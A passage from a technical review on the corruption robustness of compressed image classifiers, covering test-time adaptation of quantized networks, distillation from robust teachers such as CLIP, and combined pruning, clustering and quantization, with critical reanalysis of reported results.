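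On ImageNet-C at severity 5, ZOA raised the accuracy of a 4-bit ViT-B from 48.0% to 52.1% on its first pass through the 15 corruptions, and to 53.4% on its tenth. The first-pass figure is a better estimate of accuracy under unfamiliar conditions, because by the tenth pass the network has adapted to every corruption nine times. ZOA raised an 8-bit ResNet-50 from 18.3% to 35.0%, but only recomputing the network's normalization statistics on the test images reached 31.6%.

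Cha and colleagues instead correct the activations just before quantization. Their method, QuAR, keeps running averages of each channel's mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ on the test images and moves each activation $x$ towards the clean values $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$:

$$\hat{x}=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\left[(x-\mu_t)\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}+\mu_s\right].$$

Suppose a channel's activations have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on foggy ones. An activation of 1.7 is one standard deviation above the foggy mean, so the full correction would move it to 3, one standard deviation above the clean mean. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the method moves it only halfway, to 2.35. The method uses this partial correction in the last four blocks and the full correction just before the classifier head. Correcting the first four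 blocks instead made a 6-bit network much worse, because later layers compounded the errors.

Unlike the experiments with Recti-Q, this study also adapted the full-precision network:

| Precision | Before | After QuAR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55.6% | 59.4% | 3.8 |
| 8 bits | 54.4% | 60.4% | 6.1 |
| 6 bits | 47.7% | 54.4% | 6.7 |
| 4 bits | 47.3% | 53.6% | 6.3 |
| 3 bits | 28.4% | 36.0% | 7.6 |

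More than half of the gain at 4 bits is therefore a general benefit of adaptation. The other 2.5 points close about 30% of the 8.3-point gap that quantization caused. The researchers chose $\lambda$ using the 6-bit network's accuracy on the same corruptions. This may slightly favour the quantized networks, but other values of $\lambda$ gave similar results.

A stronger adaptation method improves both full-precision and quantized networks but does not remove the gap between them. In *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), PACE reaches 67.0% with a full-precision ViT-B and 65.0% with an 8-bit one.

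QuAR is practical on small devices. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer board for robots and cameras, it added about 7% to the time per image, while ZOA doubled it. TENT and three other gradient-based methods ran out of memory there with batches of 64 images. QuAR can also process one image at a time, but it still needs averages from earlier images taken under similar conditions. In the main tests, the researchers reset these averages whenever the corruption changed. When they instead skipped the resets and gradually gave older images less weight, the 6-bit network lost only about half a point.

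Noise remains the hardest problem. QuAR raised the 4-bit network's accuracy on low-contrast images from 21.6% to 37.7%, but on Gaussian noise only from 45.3% to 47.1%, still about nine points below the unadapted 8-bit network. Recti-Q's correction also recovered far more accuracy on low-contrast images than on noisy ones. Shifting and rescaling activations can undo much of the effect of low contrast, but it can't remove random errors that differ from pixel to pixel. For a camera that often works in the dark, keeping the activations at 8 bits is probably better than trying to repair a 4-bit network afterwards.

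## Small students distilled from ordinary and robust teachers

*Recti-Q* used distillation to repair a quantized network, but distillation is usually a way to train a smaller one. The student often does worse on corrupted images than its larger teacher but better than the same small network trained without a teacher. If the teacher doesn't fit on the device, the relevant comparison is with the undistilled network.

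Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) give enough numbers for both comparisons in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*. They distilled CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, into four networks, using the standard loss and clean ImageNet images. The teacher had 13.7 times as many weights as the smallest student. It scored 79.9% on clean images and had an mCE of 60.2 on ImageNet-C. The reference model for mCE is evidently AlexNet, because the undistilled ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 matches the figure Hendrycks and Dietterich reported.

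| Student | Clean, undistilled | Clean, distilled | mCE, undistilled | mCE, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 66.5% | 74.5% | 94.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.8% | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| ViT-S | 77.8% | 79.3% | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| ViT-B | 79.9% | 78.6% | 54.5 | 61.5 |

The distilled ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) is 8.8 points higher than its teacher's and 7.7 points lower than that of an undistilled ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about 60% of ImageNet-C images, so a 7.7-point drop in mCE means a gain of roughly six percentage points in accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 1.7 on clean ones. The distilled ViT-S, a small vision transformer, has a lower mCE than both its teacher and an undistilled ViT-S.

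The larger distilled ViT-B is less robust than both. Its undistilled version was already more robust than CLIP, so training it to imitate CLIP probably made it worse. Missing augmentation may be part of the reason. The paper's main text says plain distillation used no augmentation, but its appendix says all the vision transformers used a strong augmentation recipe. Either way, it makes sense to compare the teacher's mCE with the student's before distilling.

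The large gain for ResNet-34 is probably inflated, because its undistilled version reached only 66.5% accuracy on clean images. The smaller ResNet-18 that Xiao and colleagues quantized reached 71.06% before quantization.

### Ordinary teachers and unfamiliar styles

CLIP is an unusual teacher because it was trained on far more varied images than its students. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used a more typical pair, a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, to compare plain distillation with 15 more elaborate methods on five datasets. Three datasets test the student on a style of image it wasn't trained on, such as sketches. The other two contain a misleading correlation that changes between training and testing. None tests robustness to noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, so the results are only indirect evidence about corrupted images.

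| Dataset | Change in the test images | Teacher | Undistilled student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style | 82.59% | 75.99% | 81.12% |
| OfficeHome | Style | 70.74% | 63.47% | 65.44% |
| DomainNet | Style | 38.80% | 34.42% | 37.50% |
| CelebA-Blond | Link between hair colour and gender | 84.74% | 83.91% | 84.55% |
| ColorMNIST | Link between colour and digit | 11.93% | 11.01% | 12.86% |

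On average across the five datasets, the undistilled student trails the teacher by 4.0 points, and distillation recovers 2.5 of those points. On the three style datasets, the share of the gap recovered ranges from about a quarter on OfficeHome to more than three-quarters on PACS.

Distillation barely helps on ColorMNIST, a two-class task where random guessing would score 50%. A digit's colour usually matches its label in the training set but matches only 10% of the time in the test set, so a network that uses only colour scores about 10%. The teacher does little better because it also relies on colour, so it can't teach the student to ignore it.

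None of the elaborate methods had a higher average than plain distillation, and three had a lower average than the undistilled student. Matching the teacher's early layers seems especially risky. On PACS, adding a term that matched the first, second or third of four layers lowered the student's accuracy from 81.1% to between 71.7% and 75.7%. Matching the fourth layer raised it to 82.1%.

The results for ResNet-18 may also overstate how much distillation helps other students. ResNet-18 gained 5.1 points on PACS, while the changes for five other small networks ranged from −0.7 to 2.2 points.

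Zhang and colleagues conclude that the teacher's robustness limits the student's, which is plausible, but their direct test is weak. They compared an ordinary teacher with one trained by invariant risk minimization, which penalizes reliance on cues whose link to the label varies between training sets. On OfficeHome, the two teachers scored 70.23% and 70.29%, and their students scored 64.75% and 64.91%. The teachers' scores are too close for this comparison to show much about the effect of a robust teacher. On ColorMNIST, the robust teacher scored 2.8 points higher and its student 1.1 points higher, but the student's gain is no larger than the standard deviation of plain distillation on that dataset in the main experiments, about 1.2 points.

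A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student. A ResNeXt-50 teacher scored 83.3% on PACS, slightly more than the ResNet-50, but its student reached only 78.8%.

### The same augmentation with and without a teacher

In *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, Raza, Tariq and Son (August 2026) trained students on CIFAR-100 with and without an ordinary teacher. All the students had the same augmentation, optimizer and training time, so any difference should come from the teacher. The study reports mCE on the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C, only at severity 5. It defines mCE without naming a reference model, so the values are useful only for comparing networks within the study.

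| Teacher and student | Clean, undistilled | Clean, distilled | mCE, undistilled | mCE, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 78.79% | 80.22% | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 73.33% | 74.74% | 95.9 | 93.7 |
| ResNet-32×4, ResNet-8×4 | 71.90% | 73.32% | 99.6 | 98.1 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-40-1 | 71.49% | 73.38% | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| VGG-13, VGG-8 | 71.10% | 73.68% | 87.0 | 85.6 |

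Plain distillation lowered mCE for all five students, and for a sixth, ShuffleNet-V2, from 88.5 to 86.9. But errors on severely corrupted images (severity 5) fell by only 1 to 2%, while errors on clean images fell by 5 to 9%. Part of this difference arises because networks make many more errors at severity 5, so correcting the same number of images reduces errors by a smaller percentage. Still, these results suggest that an ordinary teacher mostly makes a student a slightly better classifier, without adding much robustness beyond that.

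A poor teacher can harm the student. One method in the comparison has the student imitate a version of the teacher saved early in training. This raised ResNet-18's mCE to 90.9, worse than with no teacher, and lowered its clean accuracy to 73.94%. The results were similar for most other pairs, although ResNet-8×4 had its lowest mCE with this method.

Raza and colleagues propose the reverse, training the student to resemble the finished teacher and differ from the teacher from early in training. They reason that networks rely on texture and background early in training and less so later. Compared with plain distillation, their method lowered mCE by 0.2 to 0.8 for five of the six students and raised it by 0.5 for the other. The standard deviations over three runs were around 0.4, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

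### Distillation with blended images

Changing the images on which the student imitates its teacher appears to help more. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, used mixup, which blends two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j .$$

The share $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The teacher classifies the blend, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 2. On CIFAR-100, the student never uses the true labels. It is a reduced MobileNetV2 with 2.61 million weights, and its four teachers are much larger networks trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-100.

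Mixup and distillation worked better together than separately on clean images. The student scored 79.52% with ordinary training, 81.05% with mixup alone, 82.83% with distillation alone from a large ConvNeXt, and 86.30% with both. The teacher scored 92.17%.

The next table gives accuracy gains over the baseline student in percentage points, averaged over the five severities of CIFAR-100-C. The gains are calculated from the paper's accuracies on six types of corruption.

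| Images | Baseline accuracy | ConvNeXt-Large teacher | ViT-B teacher | ResNet152V2 teacher | ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.05% | 5.25 | 4.75 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | 60.75% | 19.08 | 14.46 | 9.00 | 10.29 |
| Motion blur | 60.09% | 10.99 | 11.64 | 6.28 | 3.70 |
| Fog | 69.02% | 10.90 | 8.72 | 5.82 | 3.05 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.39% | 6.84 | 6.17 | 9.27 | 5.51 |
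| JPEG | 52.06% | 4.21 | 7.69 | 6.13 | 0.67 |
| Pixelate | 52.89% | 1.50 | 1.42 | −0.45 | −4.74 |
| Average of the six corruptions | 51.70% | 8.92 | 8.35 | 6.01 | 3.08 |

All four students gained about three to four points more on corrupted images than on clean ones. The teachers with the highest clean accuracy produced the largest average gains, but the ResNet152V2 teacher was best for noise.

Severity matters as much as the type of corruption. These are the gains with the ConvNeXt-Large teacher:

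| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 6.32 | 15.66 | 39.01 |
| Fog | 5.92 | 9.86 | 17.95 |
| Motion blur | 7.80 | 11.75 | 13.34 |
| JPEG | 5.99 | 4.28 | 3.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.94 | 4.67 | 3.21 |
| Pixelate | 5.44 | 2.57 | −1.40 |

At severity 5, distillation more than doubles accuracy on low-contrast images, from 26.87% to 65.88%. On Gaussian noise of the same severity, accuracy rises only from 6.06% to 9.27%, so the student is still useless there. Pixelation reverses the benefit. The student with the ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher falls below the baseline from severity 2 onwards and is 10 points worse at severity 4. The others fall below it from severity 3 or 4. (The paper gives identical pixelation results at severities 2 to 5 for the ConvNeXt-Large and ViT-B teachers, which is probably a copying error, so one of those two columns is unreliable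 for pixelation.)

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the teacher, because the paper describes the baseline as a student trained with mixup alone in one passage and without mixup in another. The baseline's clean accuracy is identical to the mixup student's, but its average confidence is 95.3%, compared with 91.2%. If the baseline didn't use mixup, then mixup could explain the extra three or four points on corrupted images. *AugMix* (2019) reports that mixup without any teacher lowered average error on CIFAR-100-C from 55.6% to 52.6%. The AugMix method lowered it to 38.3%, a much larger improvement than any of these teachers gave, though with different networks.

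Medina and colleagues suggest that mixup teaches students to rely on smooth transitions across an image, which pixelation replaces with uniform blocks. If the baseline also used mixup, this can't explain why the students do worse than the baseline on pixelated images.

They also link the students' robustness to linearity. A network is linear between two images if its prediction for a blend is the same blend of its predictions for the originals. For a half-and-half mixture of an apple and a bicycle, it would give each about 50%. The departure from this, with $p(x)$ for the predicted probabilities, is

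$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NL}}(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\lambda p(x_i)+(1-\lambda)p(x_j)\,\big\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)\Big].$$

All four students were more linear than their teachers, so the students weren't simply copying them. The ResNet152V2 student had by far the largest gain in linearity but only the third-largest average gain on corrupted images, so the paper is wrong to claim that the gains in linearity and robustness follow the same order.

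*Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) also reports a benefit from mixup. On images corrupted with snow and frost, a small ShuffleNet distilled with mixup beat its teacher, the same network trained without distillation, and one distilled without mixup. Cutout, which blacks out part of each training image, did not help. Neither study shows that the benefit carries over to ImageNet-C. On clean ImageNet, the best student in the 2026 study gained 1.5 points, compared with 5.25 on CIFAR-100.

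### Adversarial images made from the teacher

Zhou and colleagues also changed the training images, but they used a robust teacher to create them. Their method, discrete adversarial distillation (DAD), relies on a VQGAN, a network that compresses a picture into a grid of codes and then redraws it. The version they used has 16,384 possible codes and turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 28-by-28 grid of them. DAD makes each new training image in four steps:

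1. Pass a clean image through the VQGAN.
2. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the teacher's error.
3. Pass the changed image through the VQGAN again.
4. Keep the result only if the teacher still classifies it correctly.

The second pass through the VQGAN makes the image useful for more than defence against attacks. An adversarial perturbation is normally a faint pattern that people can't see. The VQGAN can only produce images that its codes can represent, so it can't reproduce that pattern exactly and instead tends to visibly change details such as texture.

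With $\theta$ for the student, $\phi$ for the teacher and $Q$ for the VQGAN, the training loss is

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\theta(x)\big)+a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\phi(x)\,\|\,\theta(x)\big)+a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\phi(Q(x'))\,\|\,\theta(Q(x'))\big),$$

where $a=0.5$ and the altered image comes from

$$x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\phi(x')\big),\qquad\text{kept only if } \phi(Q(x')) \text{ gives the label } y .$$

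The first two terms are ordinary distillation on the clean image. The last term trains the student to match the teacher on the generated image. It doesn't use the true label, because the generated image may no longer fit that label.

DAD generates the images once and reuses them, so training takes about twice the usual compute. Discrete adversarial training (DAT), a similar method that needs no teacher, generates new images from the network while it trains and takes about 3.5 times the usual compute.

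The paper also gives a theoretical argument for preferring teachers with diverse training data, but the case for them has to rest on the experiments. The paper shows that a network's error on new images is at most its error on the training images plus a term that grows with the distance between the two sets. It then puts an upper limit on how much two teachers' generated images can differ in their distance from the test images, but this doesn't establish which teacher's images are closer.

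### Which teacher is best for ImageNet-C

Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with DAD under four teachers. The first row of the table shows the undistilled network. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Teacher | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 76.7 | 36.1% | 24.0% |
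| ViT-B trained with DAT | 80.4% | 65.6 | 40.4% | 29.6% |
| DrViT-S | 78.5% | 67.4 | 42.0% | 30.1% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 version | 76.4% | 70.2 | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-L version | 75.7% | 67.4 | 51.6% | 35.8% |

The ViT-B trained with DAT is the best teacher for ImageNet-C but the worst for renditions and sketches, where the larger CLIP is best. This is because the teachers have the same strengths themselves. The DAT network has an mCE of 44.7 and scores 47.3% on ImageNet-R, while CLIP has an mCE of 60.2 and scores 87.7%. CLIP learned from web pictures, which include many drawings and paintings but relatively few images with artificial noise or blur. The DAT network and DrViT-S, a transformer that represents images partly as discrete codes, learned only from ImageNet.

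An engineer should choose a teacher by its results on the kind of images the student will classify. Size is a poor guide, since Wang and colleagues found that larger models aren't necessarily more robust to corruption.

Changes in clean accuracy also affect mCE. With the DAT teacher, the student gains 4.3 points on clean images and roughly nine on corrupted ones, while with the larger CLIP it gains about seven points on corrupted images but loses a little clean accuracy. The DAT teacher still produces the better student on both kinds of image, but more of that student's gain on corrupted images reflects a general improvement in accuracy.

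None of these students comes close to the best teacher. The ResNet-50 distilled from the DAT teacher has an mCE of 65.6, about a third of the way from the undistilled network's 76.7 to the teacher's 44.7.

### Teacher outputs and generated images

DAD combines two possible sources of robustness, the teacher's outputs and the additional images. Results for plain distillation on clean images help separate their effects. All figures in the next table are mCE on ImageNet-C.

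| Student | Teacher | Undistilled | Teacher outputs on clean images | Teacher outputs and generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CLIP ViT-L | 94.5 | 77.1 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-34 | ViT-B with DAT | 94.5 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L | 76.7 | 69.0 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B with DAT | 76.7 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| ViT-S | CLIP ViT-L | 63.9 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| ViT-B | CLIP ViT-L | 54.5 | 61.5 | 53.2 |

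For ResNet-50, distilling on clean images alone gives 7.7 of the 9.3 points of improvement with the CLIP teacher and 10.4 of the 11.1 with the DAT teacher. Adding the generated images gives the rest, but with CLIP it also lowers clean accuracy from 77.8% to 75.7%, so plain distillation may be better for a device that mostly processes clean images.

For the smaller students, ResNet-34 and ViT-S, the generated images make the results worse. With CLIP as the teacher, ResNet-34's clean accuracy falls from 74.5% to 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute ResNet-34's low accuracy with DAD to the large capacity gap between teacher and student. But plain distillation has the same gap, and the 11-point drop is large enough that the two sets of runs may also have differed in their training schedules.

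The paper reports the effect of the generated images without the teacher's outputs only for ViT-B. Trained on those images with ordinary labels, ViT-B has an mCE of 53.0 on ImageNet-C, slightly better than the full method's 53.2. Augmentation could therefore account for the whole gain over the undistilled ViT-B's 54.5. On ImageNet-R, however, adding the teacher's outputs raises accuracy from 51.7% to 65.1%. This fits with CLIP being far better than ViT-B at renditions but worse at corruptions.

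Generated images alone might also help ResNet-50, but without that experiment we can't tell. Some training methods that need no teacher do about as well. Debiased training, which mixes the shapes and textures of different pictures, gave ResNet-50 an mCE of 67.6 and 76.9% clean accuracy, compared with 67.4 and 75.7% for DAD with CLIP. For ViT-B, DAT without a teacher reached an mCE of 44.7, compared with 53.2 for DAD and 47.5 for the two combined.

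How the student uses the generated images matters less for corruptions than for other shifts. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) found that students can inherit much of a teacher's resistance to adversarial attacks even when they train only on clean images. Their method, ARD, goes further and trains the student to give the same output for an altered image as the teacher gives for the original. With the same CLIP teacher and generated images as DAD, ARD gave ViT-B a slightly better mCE (52.1) but scored almost 10 points lower on ImageNet-R (55.6%).

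### Teachers trained on corrupted images

A teacher trained on noise and blur seems a natural choice for making a student robust to them. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained teachers on the 15 main corruptions and distilled them into students using only clean images. The students' accuracy combines results on clean images and on the benchmark's four extra corruptions, which include speckle noise.

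Their method trains the student to match how similar the teacher's activations are for each pair of images in a batch. It doesn't use the teacher's class probabilities, so the teacher can have learned a different set of classes. With a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 52.03% to 57.39%. Matching the activations directly, at the same layers, reached only 52.20%, so what the student is trained to match can matter as much as which teacher it has.

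Because the student was trained without corrupted images, this is good evidence that a teacher can pass on some robustness by itself. But the method is a poor substitute for augmentation. Averaged over three network designs, it recovered only about a third of the gap between the original CIFAR-100 students and students trained directly with corruptions. The test corruptions also closely resemble the teacher's training corruptions, as speckle noise does Gaussian noise, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar ones. The experiments also aren't about compression, and some students were up to 25 times larger than their teachers.

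### Newer large teachers

Research from 2025 and 2026 has produced stronger teachers and more compact students, but much of it compares distilled students only with each other. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains small versions of CLIP to reproduce the teacher's relations between images as well as its outputs. These students make fewer errors on ImageNet-C than students trained with an earlier method, CLIP-KD. The paper divides each student's mCE by the CLIP-KD student's mCE, which shows progress in distillation but not whether either student outperforms a small network trained without a teacher.

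*Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion* (2025) combines an ordinary ResNet teacher with CLIP to train a ResNet-8×4 on clean CIFAR-100. This student is more accurate on corrupted images than one trained by plain distillation from the ResNet teacher, and the gap is large for some corruptions. The result fits the evidence that a teacher trained on broader data is more useful than one trained on the same images as the student.

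*DINOv3* (2025) distills a model with 7 billion weights into a family of networks, the smallest of which are a reasonable size for an edge device. Its ViT-S has 21 million weights, slightly fewer than ResNet-50. The paper emphasizes how little quality distillation loses, but its main comparison with the teacher uses a student with 840 million weights, far too large for most cameras. The ViT-S is 40 times smaller than that student and could lose much more quality.

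When the type of corruption is known in advance, the student can train on it directly. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) trains and tests students on severely degraded ImageNet-100 images, with the same distortion at the same severity in both stages. Its students beat both baselines on Gaussian noise and blur. Using matching distortions is realistic for a camera with a fixed defect, such as a permanently blurred lens, but not for one whose images may be affected by fog one day and sensor noise the next.

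## Pruning, clustering and quantization applied together

Most of the experiments so far compressed each network in only one way, but engineers often combine methods to save more memory. Da Silva and colleagues tested such combinations on corrupted images, using TensorFlow and LiteRT, a common set of tools for running networks on phones and other small devices. They applied 15 compression recipes to each of ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. On CIFAR-10-C, 31 of the 45 compressed networks had an mCE no worse than their uncompressed version's, and the count was the same on CIFAR-100-C. But most of the compressed networks also had more training than the originals, and the experiment can't separate the effect of compression from that of the extra training.

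### Weight clustering

Some of the recipes use weight clustering, which makes many weights share a few values. Abouelseoud and Kachatkou (2020), who introduced TensorFlow's version, give the example of a layer with 16 weights of 32 bits each. The software groups the weights by value into four clusters, stores one shared value (the centroid) for each cluster, and replaces every weight with a 2-bit index that points to a centroid. The four centroids take 128 bits and the indices take 32, so the layer shrinks from 512 bits to 160.

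Larger layers shrink more because the centroids become a negligible part of the compressed size. Da Silva and colleagues used 16 clusters, which need 4-bit indices, so a large layer could shrink to about an eighth of its original size.

A 4-bit quantization grid also has 16 values, but they are evenly spaced. Centroids can go wherever the weights are, so an outlier can have its own centroid without making the steps coarser for the other weights. But centroids are still floating-point numbers, so an ordinary chip does the same arithmetic as before and runs no faster.

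Clustering moves the weights, so the network needs fine-tuning afterwards. If $w_i$ is a weight, $c_k$ is a centroid and $a_i$ is the index of the centroid that $w_i$ uses, the gradient for the centroid is the sum of its members' gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}=\sum_{i:\,a_i=k}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

All the weights in a cluster then change together. TensorFlow's *Weight clustering comprehensive guide* warns that clustering a network from the start of training gives poor accuracy, so developers normally cluster a network that is already trained and then train it further.

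### Preserving the previous step

Applying these methods one after another can undo the earlier ones. Suppose a pruned layer has the weights 0, 0, 0.06, 0.50 and 0.54. Clustering them into two groups replaces each weight with its group's average, 0.02 or 0.52, so both zeros become 0.02 and the layer is no longer sparse. Quantization-aware training (QAT) also undoes earlier steps, because it updates every weight separately. Pruned weights move away from zero, and weights that shared a value no longer do.

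*TensorFlow Model Optimization Toolkit* (Abouelseoud and Zhelezina, 2021) describes versions of each step that avoid this. Sparsity-preserving clustering reserves a centroid for zero, so the pruned weights stay at zero. In the example, the centroids could be 0 and 0.52. The preserving versions of QAT keep the zeros, the clusters or both while the network learns to tolerate rounding.

The final conversion to 8-bit integers needs no such protection, because zero maps exactly to an integer and equal weights with the same scale round to the same integer.

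### Results for the 15 recipes

Da Silva and colleagues adapted networks trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and then compressed them. Pruning removed 50% of the weights. The table gives the average mCE of the three networks, each relative to its own uncompressed version, before and after conversion to 8-bit integers.

| Recipe | CIFAR-10-C, before | CIFAR-10-C, 8-bit | CIFAR-100-C, before | CIFAR-100-C, 8-bit | Size reduction, 8-bit |
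|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other compression | 100 | 105.5 | 100 | 109.0 | 4.1× |
| Pruning | 88.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 105.4 | 5.6× |
| Clustering | 89.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 103.6 | 6.4× |
| Pruning and clustering | 88.9 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 102.6 | 7.8× |
| QAT | 88.1 | 141.8 | 94.6 | 117.2 | 4.2× |
| Clustering and QAT | 89.9 | 89.7 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 6.3× |
| Pruning and QAT | 88.9 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 5.6× |
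| Pruning, clustering and QAT | 92.2 | 92.1 | 100.5 | 101.2 | 8.3× |

(The size reductions are for the CIFAR-10 networks.)

The best result on CIFAR-10-C came from a ResNet-50 with pruning, clustering and QAT, converted to 8 bits. Its mCE was 76.7, and its file shrank by a factor of 8.13, from 91 megabytes to about 11. The worst result came from a ResNet-50 with QAT alone, also converted to 8 bits. Its mCE was 201.7, which means it made about twice as many errors on corrupted images as the original, and its clean accuracy was only 62.89%.

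Retraining may explain the pattern in the table. Direct conversion to 8 bits, the only recipe without retraining, raised the average mCE on both datasets. Conversion after pruning, clustering or both, without QAT, also raised it, by 3.2 to 6.0 on CIFAR-10-C and by 5.5 to 7.4 on CIFAR-100-C. Every recipe that retrained the network and stopped before conversion had an average mCE below 100 on CIFAR-10-C, and all but one did on CIFAR-100-C.

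### Better robustness or just better accuracy?

The best ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 88% to 92.67%, and this alone would lower its mCE. Let $e$ be the original network's clean error, $e'$ the compressed network's, and $x_c$ the extra error that corruption $c$ causes, averaged over severities. If compression leaves $x_c$ unchanged, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{e'+x_c}{e+x_c}.$$

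This is below 1 whenever $e'$ is smaller than $e$, even though corruption adds as many points of error as before. For the ResNet-50, $e$ is 12% and $e'$ is 7.33%. If corruption adds 20 points of error, about as much as it added for the dense ResNet-18 in the lottery-ticket experiments, the mCE is $27.33/32$, or 85.4%. The gain in clean accuracy would then account for 14.6 of the 23.3 points by which the mCE fell. The other 8.7 would mean that corruption added about 2.8 fewer points of error after compression than before.

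We can't do this calculation exactly, because the paper doesn't report raw accuracies on corrupted images. But it does give both clean accuracy and mCE for the best and worst networks, which allows a comparison of the relative changes in error:

| Network and recipe | Dataset | Clean error | Change in clean error | Change in corrupted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pruning, clustering and QAT, 8-bit | CIFAR-10 | 12% to 7.3% | −39% | −23% |
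| MobileNetV2, pruning and QAT, 8-bit | CIFAR-10 | 10% to 5.7% | −43% | −22% |
| VGG-19, QAT | CIFAR-100 | 44% to 34.6% | −21% | −13% |
| MobileNetV2, pruning | CIFAR-10 | 10% to 11.1% | +11% | +5% |
| MobileNetV2, QAT, 8-bit | CIFAR-100 | 28% to 45.3% | +62% | +30% |
| ResNet-50, QAT, 8-bit | CIFAR-10 | 12% to 37.1% | +209% | +102% |

Corrupted error moves in the same direction as clean error in every row, but only about half as far. The mCE in this experiment therefore seems to measure mostly whether a network became a better or worse classifier overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly attributed most of the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet to higher accuracy. Relative mCE would have been a better measure here.

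### The missing control

Extra training could have produced the gains in clean accuracy. Each stage of fine-tuning lasted up to 30 passes through the data, so a network that went through pruning, clustering and QAT could have had up to 90 more passes than the original. Clustering and QAT stopped early after five passes without improvement, but pruning had no early stopping because it needs to run to the end of its schedule. Pruning also had the lowest average mCE on CIFAR-10-C.

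The original networks had plenty of room to improve. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88% for ResNet-50 and 72% for VGG-19, while the dense ResNet-18 in the lottery-ticket experiments reached 95.1%. Abouelseoud and Zhelezina used the same tools on a MobileNet with 94.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and clustering with QAT lowered this to 94.52% after conversion. On ImageNet, pruning, clustering and QAT together lowered another MobileNet's accuracy from 70.98% to 68.63%. None of the compressed image classifiers in their tables was more accurate than its uncompressed version, so these tools do not normally raise accuracy.

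A fair test needs a second dense network, the control, which gets the extra training without the compression:

1. Record how many passes each stage of the compression recipe takes.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original network for the same number of passes, with the same optimizer and learning rates, but without masks, centroids or rounding.
3. Repeat both procedures with several random seeds.
4. Measure the original, the control and the compressed network on clean and corrupted images.

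With $E$ for error on corrupted images, the total change then splits into two parts:

$$E_{\text{compressed}}-E_{\text{original}}=\big(E_{\text{compressed}}-E_{\text{control}}\big)+\big(E_{\text{control}}-E_{\text{original}}\big).$$

The difference in error between the compressed network and the control is the effect of compression, and the difference between the control and the original is the effect of extra training. Suppose the original's error is 32%, the control's is 23% and the compressed network's is 24.5%. Compression would have added 1.5 points of error, and extra training would have removed 9. The mCE would be about 77, which could be mistaken for a large benefit from compression.

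In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) ran this control on clean images. They pruned networks in cycles with learning-rate rewinding, then trained dense networks for equally long on the same schedule. On standard datasets, the dense networks matched or beat the best pruned ones. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, extra training alone did as well as any pruning that left more than 1% of the weights.

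Extra training did not explain all of pruning's benefit. When Jin and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some training images, pruning beat extra training on 9 of 13 benchmarks, probably because a smaller network is less able to memorize wrong labels. Wrong training labels are a different problem from noise in the test images, and Jin and colleagues didn't test corrupted images. Their result makes extra training a likely explanation for gains in clean accuracy, both here and in the lottery-ticket experiments, but the same control still needs to be run on CIFAR-10-C.

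More training can't fully explain Da Silva and colleagues' results either. The networks with all three methods went through the most training stages, yet their average mCE on CIFAR-10-C was 92.2 before conversion, compared with 88.0 for pruning alone. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from the first round of retraining, and each further compression method then slightly reduces robustness.

### Failures after integer conversion

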